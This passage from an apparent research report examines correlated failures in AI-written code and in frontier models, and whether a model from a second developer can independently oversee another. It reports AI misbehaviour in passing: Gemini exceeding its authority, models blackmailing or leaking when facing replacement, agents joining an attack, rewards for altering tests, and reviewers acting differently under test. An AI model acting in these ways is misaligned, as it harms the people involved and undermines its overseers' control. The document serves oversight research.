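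Agents that work in existing projects behave differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found 3,988 different external packages in 7,888 proposed changes, and only 1.3 per cent of the changes added a new dependency. An agent that starts a new version from an empty folder has no list of libraries to follow, so it is probably closer to Wang and colleagues' case.

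*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks each library release an agent chooses against the package registry and blocks outdated ones. The tool moved the agent to the latest release in 91 of 96 runs that had begun with an old one. This removes many known flaws, but if every version then uses the same new release, the library is still a common dependency. An assessor also has to look for libraries that should not be there. A few of Acher and Jézéquel's chess engines called an existing chess library instead of computing the moves themselves.

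Different models can also introduce the same security weakness in their own code. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three models on identical requests. Every folder-watching script from all three models let a configuration setting direct it to files outside its proper area.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

An agent usually tests the code it has written, but the tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose the plant must shut down at 150 bar or above, and the agent programs the shutdown only for pressures above 150. If it then reads its own code to write the tests, it may record "no shutdown at 150" as the expected answer. The program then passes those tests, as does any other version with the same fault.

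In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same session, detected about 14 per cent of the faults. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected more, but still only about 25 per cent. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its tests produced more tests but did not close the gap.

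*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 agent-written structural engineering programs that had failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

Review by a model catches some of what tests miss, especially if the request is specific. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review their own insecure code for security identified it as vulnerable in 70 of 89 cases. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so this does not measure how often the models raise false alarms. Adding a different model as a reviewer increases coverage but leaves large gaps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the reviewers' combined findings matched only 56.7 per cent of planted errors. *Loop Engineering* (2026) warns that a reviewer given the builder's premises and context may just restate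 the builder's conclusion, so the reviewer should start from the requirements.

### What to vary and what to check first

The tests should be ready before the coding agents write any versions. A person, or an agent in a fresh session, can write them from the specification, taking the expected answers from a source independent of the coding agents. For each condition, they should include the smallest input that exercises it and the awkward cases around it, such as flat triangles and readings exactly at a limit. If these cases reveal an ambiguity like the one about angles, the project can correct the specification before any coding agent reads it.

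Next, the project should generate several versions with its strongest model and record how often they fail. In Ron and colleagues' data, all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex completed the million inputs without a failure, so any one of them would have failed less often than the average group of three. The 200 acceptance cases could not have revealed this, because the faulty versions had passed them too.

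If a second version still seems worthwhile, the evidence favours changing the model first, and using an existing human-written program where there is one. Changing the programming language is the next best option, and it also guards against some compiler faults. To guard against such faults, *Galápagos* (2024) used language models to generate variants of C functions. Rewording the prompt adds hardly any diversity.

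Coding agent sessions need the same isolation as human teams. An agent that can open another version's folder, or read notes saved from an earlier session, can copy a mistake without anyone noticing. The assessor should record the model, harness, prompt and files supplied for each version, and compare the installed libraries release by release.

The agents should also work separately on repairs. When a test exposes a fault, each agent should receive the failing input and the correct answer, but not another agent's repair.

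## Judging the diversity of frontier AI models built on shared data and methods

AI models can also check one another's work. The most capable models, known as frontier models, come from a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One company's model might write the control software for a power station, for example, and another company's model might review it. The argument for this arrangement is that if the first model has a flaw or a misaligned goal (one its developer did not intend), the reviewer is unlikely to have the same defect and should notice the problem.

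The argument holds only if separate development makes the two models unlikely to share a flaw, and if a model without the flaw can recognise its effects in the other's work.

A shared cause can undermine the first premise even if each model is fairly safe. Suppose each of two models has a 10 per cent chance of having a particular misaligned goal. If those chances are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both have it. But suppose both developers use a training method that has a 5 per cent chance of giving the goal to every model trained with it. If it does not, each model has an independent 5.3 per cent chance of having the goal. Each model's total risk is still about 10 per cent, but the chance that both have the goal rises to 5.3 per cent. Adding a third developer's model trained with the same method lowers the chance that all three have it only to 5.0 per cent.

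Some operators already combine models from different developers, on the grounds that different training produces different failure modes. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude oversaw the work of Google's Gemini for this reason. The oversight helped detect an incident in which Gemini exceeded its authority. But Claude also worked in a separate context, without the material that had influenced Gemini, and read the raw data instead of Gemini's summaries. A person could also see every message between the two. The incident therefore does not show how much using a second developer's model contributed. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends mixing providers but warns that models trained on similar text with similar methods "will still share many failure modes".

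Diversity is harder to judge in trained models than in ordinary programs. A program that fails on an input normally does so every time, whereas a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A model's flaw also has no line of code that an assessor could compare with another model's, so the assessor has to rely on the models' behaviour and on records of how the developers trained them.

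### Shared targets, data and methods

The nearest thing a frontier model has to a complete requirements document is what its training rewards. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, then to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. In their published guidelines, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be helpful and honest and to avoid serious harm. If graders at both companies mistakenly reward the same habit, such as sounding certain, successful training will give both models that habit. An assessor can't check for this from the guidelines, because the companies keep most of their scoring rules and training examples secret.

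If every developer improves its models until they pass the same public benchmarks, faults that those benchmarks miss can remain in all the models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten well-known benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The stronger models answered nearly every question correctly on several of them, so those benchmarks could reveal little about the faults that remained.

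Training data is probably the most important shared tool. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 and Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama models both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the largest source of text. OpenAI withheld details of the data, hardware and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4. Developers also buy from the same suppliers. Scale AI, for instance, has sold human-labelled data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Outsiders seldom know which examples went to more than one customer.

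Software frameworks and chips matter less. Meta and OpenAI have both used PyTorch, a framework for building and training models, while Google has its own framework and trains Gemini on its own chips. A fault in a framework or chip that disrupted training would probably make the model visibly worse, and its developer would look for the cause. A false claim that models learn from shared web pages is harder to notice because it does not make any model look worse than its rivals.

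The people who build the models also learned from one another. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human preferences, which developers later adapted for language models. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. People who move between companies bring knowledge and assumptions that don't appear in a list of a model's components. Developers now disclose less about their latest methods, so outsiders can't tell how closely two current training recipes match.

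The same secrecy limits research. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) could look up the size and base architecture of the open models they studied, but not consistently those of the proprietary ones.

### Copying through distillation

Programs become more alike when an engineer copies the same fix into all of them. For AI models, the closest equivalent is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.

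Chinese researchers have described in their own publications how they used the output of US models to train Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

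The US government alleges copying on a far larger scale. CyberScoop reports that in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to the Associated Press (2026), the agencies say these efforts began in late 2024 or earlier and targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that two months before the advisory, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but defended distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models.

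China rejected the September claims the next day. Its embassy in Washington had called a similar accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In talks with US officials in July, however, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

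The researchers' own papers are better evidence for an assessor than the accusations, which come from one side of a trade dispute. The papers establish that some Qwen models learned from OpenAI's outputs, but not how much of a current DeepSeek or Moonshot model's behaviour comes from an American one. Until a developer provides records of its training data, the assessor should not count such a model as independent of the American models it may have learned from.

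Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models. If one of those models was trained on GPT's answers, a company that uses GPT to check a product built on it gets less diversity than the two brand names suggest.

Similar outputs can sometimes reveal an undisclosed relationship between models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22 per cent of the test. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Two Llama models that Meta describes as related agreed slightly less often, on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

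### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. Their best-known result comes from 71 of them, which answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a harder test, taken by 349 mostly open models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

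These percentages measure only part of the problem, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of the questions and agree on a third of those, so they make the same mistake on 1.3 per cent of the questions. If both are wrong on 12 per cent and agree on 60 per cent of those, they make the same mistake on 7.2 per cent, more than five times as often. When one model reviews the other, these shared mistakes are the most dangerous kind, because comparing the two answers doesn't reveal them.

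In the 71-model data, Kim and colleagues also found that agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 14 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models are more similar. An operator who picks the best model from each developer may therefore be picking the pairs most likely to agree when they are wrong.

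Research published in 2026 used newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The average correlation between two models' errors, *r*, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would carry the same information as a panel of *k* models:

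*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

However large the panel grows, this number cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. If the nine models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of an unclear sentence.

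Correlations between pairs can still understate how often a large group fails together. For example, suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, all three are wrong on the first question and only one is wrong on each of the others. In another, none is wrong on the first question and two are wrong on each of the others. Every pair is wrong together once in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical, but all three models fail together only in the first case.

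Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for questions that 67 models from 21 providers all got wrong. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4, Grok-4.3 and Qwen3.7-Max. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations between models. Some of the 17 may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would count against every model at once. In a separate test of 18 models, all failed the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

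When Chen asked models 79 science questions with a list of possible answers, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed the same ten. With a list, one of many models can be right by guessing. A model that reviews software has no such list, so multiple-choice tests may make a mixed group of reviewers look safer than it is.

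Chen's results also give some support to mixing models. Errors correlated at 0.80 across repeated answers from the best single model, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. Three answers from different models were right about 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than three from the best one. This advantage depends on the models being similarly accurate. When Chen took every group of three from a pool of 15 models of unequal accuracy, a majority vote usually did worse than the group's best member.

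Tieman and Markou tried to find combinations that would do better. Their 38 models came from 20 providers and included GPT-5.6, a Grok model and IBM's Granite 4.1. They measured how alike two models were by how well their replies to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, since replies built in the same way compress better together than apart. Pairs that were less alike by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. They think the gain was modest partly because the available models differ so little, which they suspect is due to shared data, architectures, training methods and possibly distillation, but they did not test that explanation.

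### When one model reviews another

The study closest to the independence argument is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, judge whether fixed claims were true. The models came from five families, and the largest had 405 billion parameters. The outcome of interest was false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim and nobody raises an alarm. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors correlate at *r*, then

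false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose both models accept 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.36. False agreement is then 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8 per cent. Replacing the reviewer with an equally accurate model from another family might lower *r* to 0.26, which reduces false agreement to 8.2 per cent. But if the new reviewer accepts 25 per cent of false claims, false agreement is 9.5 per cent, and most of the benefit of the lower correlation is lost.

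The measured effect was about this small. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as from their written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 within families, but their rate of false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8. With another method, false agreement was higher between families, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so an operator learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking that its members come from different families.

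A tester can find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. If both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and match, so the error stays hidden. Back-to-back testing of programs can likewise miss a mistake that the programs share. Training a model to answer consistently will hide more shared errors from this test.

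Models also tend to err together on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Whether two models belonged to the same family made no clear difference to the correlation.

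Spiro (2026) reported much higher correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a forecasting study, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three models act almost as a single forecaster.

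Both errors in each comparison contain the same outcome, so they can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have a correlation of 1. Two who independently picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.75 if half of the events happened. The three models forecast much better than that, but a correlation of this size cannot by itself show that they reason alike. Spiro's finding that all three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is more informative.

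### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

The main objection to these studies is that two models can share many mistakes without sharing any training, because hard questions make any two models fail together. The difficulty function shows the same effect in programs.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters by reanalysing data from the leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then measured the remaining correlation. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent correlation and made some of it slightly negative.

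The method also has a weakness, because it estimates question difficulty from the same models it compares. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and data, almost no correlation remained, because the method had attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions. As the researchers added other developers' models, the correlation between the OpenAI models reappeared. If every available model had learned the same false belief, the method would attribute the resulting errors to difficulty and show no excess agreement.

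Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint failures can look independent if one assumes enough hidden differences between questions. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which differences count as ordinary difficulty. In the larger, mostly open collection of models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their skill in particular subjects, which they take as evidence of some real dependence. For the smaller collection, which includes GPT and Claude models, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to detect their dependence.

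Kohli partly answers this by measuring each item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main test. But people and models may find different items hard, so the rest need not come from shared training.

An operator who wants to know how often two models will fail together does not need to know why they do. If both approve unsafe software, it is equally unsafe whether the fault was hard to see or both models had learned the same wrong rule. The cause matters much more to anyone who wants to use shared errors as evidence of a shared origin, and from there to infer shared goals.

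### Training several models on the same data

Whether new training runs can make failures less alike depends on where the errors come from. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study a learning program that makes some random choices as it trains a classifier to sort inputs into two classes. They ask how often *k* classifiers trained this way on one data set will all be wrong about the same input.

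Suppose a single training run has a 10 per cent chance of getting a certain input wrong. At one extreme, only each run's random choices cause the error, so runs on the same data fail independently. Three runs then all fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. At the other extreme, one data set in ten is misleading and every run on it fails. Three runs on the same data then all fail 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single run does.

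Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated runs help if the learning method is replicable, meaning that when its random choices are held fixed, training on a different sample from the same source usually produces the same classifier. The classifier then depends mainly on the random choices, so a run with new ones can produce different errors. For a replicable method, the chance that all *k* classifiers are wrong shrinks exponentially as *k* grows, at a rate that depends on how often a single run fails and how replicable the method is.

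They also prove that some joint errors can be made less likely only by using more data, however many classifiers are trained. Take a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from the group, and all the classifiers may then misclassify its members. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes a sample of about 6,900. In general, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the acceptable risk.

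These theorems apply to simple classifiers and random samples. Large language models are not simple classifiers, and web text is not a random sample of what they will need to know, so collecting more of it may just repeat the same omission. The distinction between the two causes of error is still useful. If two developers' models go wrong because a subject is missing from the public web, adding a third developer's model trained on the public web will probably not help, but adding specialist records or new measurements might.

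### From shared mistakes to shared misalignment

A model can be wrong about Colombian law without having a misaligned goal, so inferring correlated misalignment from correlated mistakes requires assuming that whatever causes the mistakes also shapes what the models try to do. The inference is more plausible if the correlation comes mostly from shared data and training. If it comes mostly from hard questions, it is weak evidence about the models' goals. Researchers have measured the correlation but have not separated these causes in frontier models.

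Shared biases are somewhat better evidence than shared mistakes, because a bias affects many inputs. Spiro's three forecasters all leaned towards "yes", and Gorbett and colleagues found the same leaning in their open models. In just over half of the pairs they tested, the two models' rates of accepting false claims, measured from their written answers, added up to more than 100 per cent, so both models must have accepted some of the same false claims. Kohli's panel shared a different bias, towards saying that two sentences contradict each other. These measured tendencies appear in models from different companies, but none of them is a goal.

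Spiro also reports that human forecasters made a similar pattern of errors across five subject areas before ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that the models learned this bias from human writing, though five areas provide only weak evidence.

In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where some learned that they were about to be replaced. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking confidential information. This is direct evidence that separate development did not prevent similar misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence that the models share a goal, because they all faced scenarios that the experimenters had written to leave few harmless ways out. Like a hard question, such a scenario can lead models to the same failure for different reasons.

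Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took part in an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face and few refused. They use it to illustrate how nearly identical agents can fail together. The incident does not show whether another developer's model would have joined the attack or reported it.

Similar training pressures could produce the same trait without copying. Suppose two companies reward coding models whenever a program passes its tests. A model that alters the tests can earn the same reward as one that corrects the program, so both companies' training may favour cheating. Training may also favour confident answers, or answers that agree with the human graders, if the graders prefer them. Developers use similar rewards, so there is good reason to expect some shared faults. But how strongly a reward favours a trait depends on the examples, the graders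 and the safeguards, most of which developers keep secret. Spiro suggests that training on human preferences may have made the three forecasters alike, but does not test this.

Distillation is another possible route, and experiments have shown that it can pass on traits that a reader would not find in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who called this subliminal learning, told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes took on the obsession, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

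Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models, but generally not between unrelated ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model, so it has less effect on a different one. Some traits, including a fondness for raccoons, did not transfer at all. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. If that is right, ordinary training may not produce the effect.

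The transferred trait may also differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences in a Qwen model and found that training on one could strengthen others, especially similar ones. An inspector who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a related one.

These results suggest that a Chinese model built on its own base model is unlikely to pick up a hidden goal from Claude or GPT by training on their unrelated outputs. It can still learn any behavior that is visible in those outputs. If Claude or GPT flatters users, for example, a model trained on those conversations will probably learn to flatter too. A model built directly on another developer's open model is at greater risk of having a hidden goal, because it starts with all of that model's parameters, including any that produce the goal.

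None of these studies measured whether two frontier models from different developers share a lasting misaligned goal. The possibility is an inference from their similar data, rewards and behaviour in tests. It is a further inference that such models would cover for each other, since two models might both cheat on their own tasks and still report each other, for instance if training has rewarded them for finding faults in others' work.

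An operator can test part of this directly by planting sabotage in software and asking models to review it. Comparing another developer's model with a second copy of the model that wrote the software would show how much switching developers improves detection. As when testing programs, a reviewer that catches all of 4,600 randomly chosen cases very probably misses no more than 1 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. The result would not cover sabotage that the test's designers failed to imagine, or a reviewer that behaves differently when it recognises a test.
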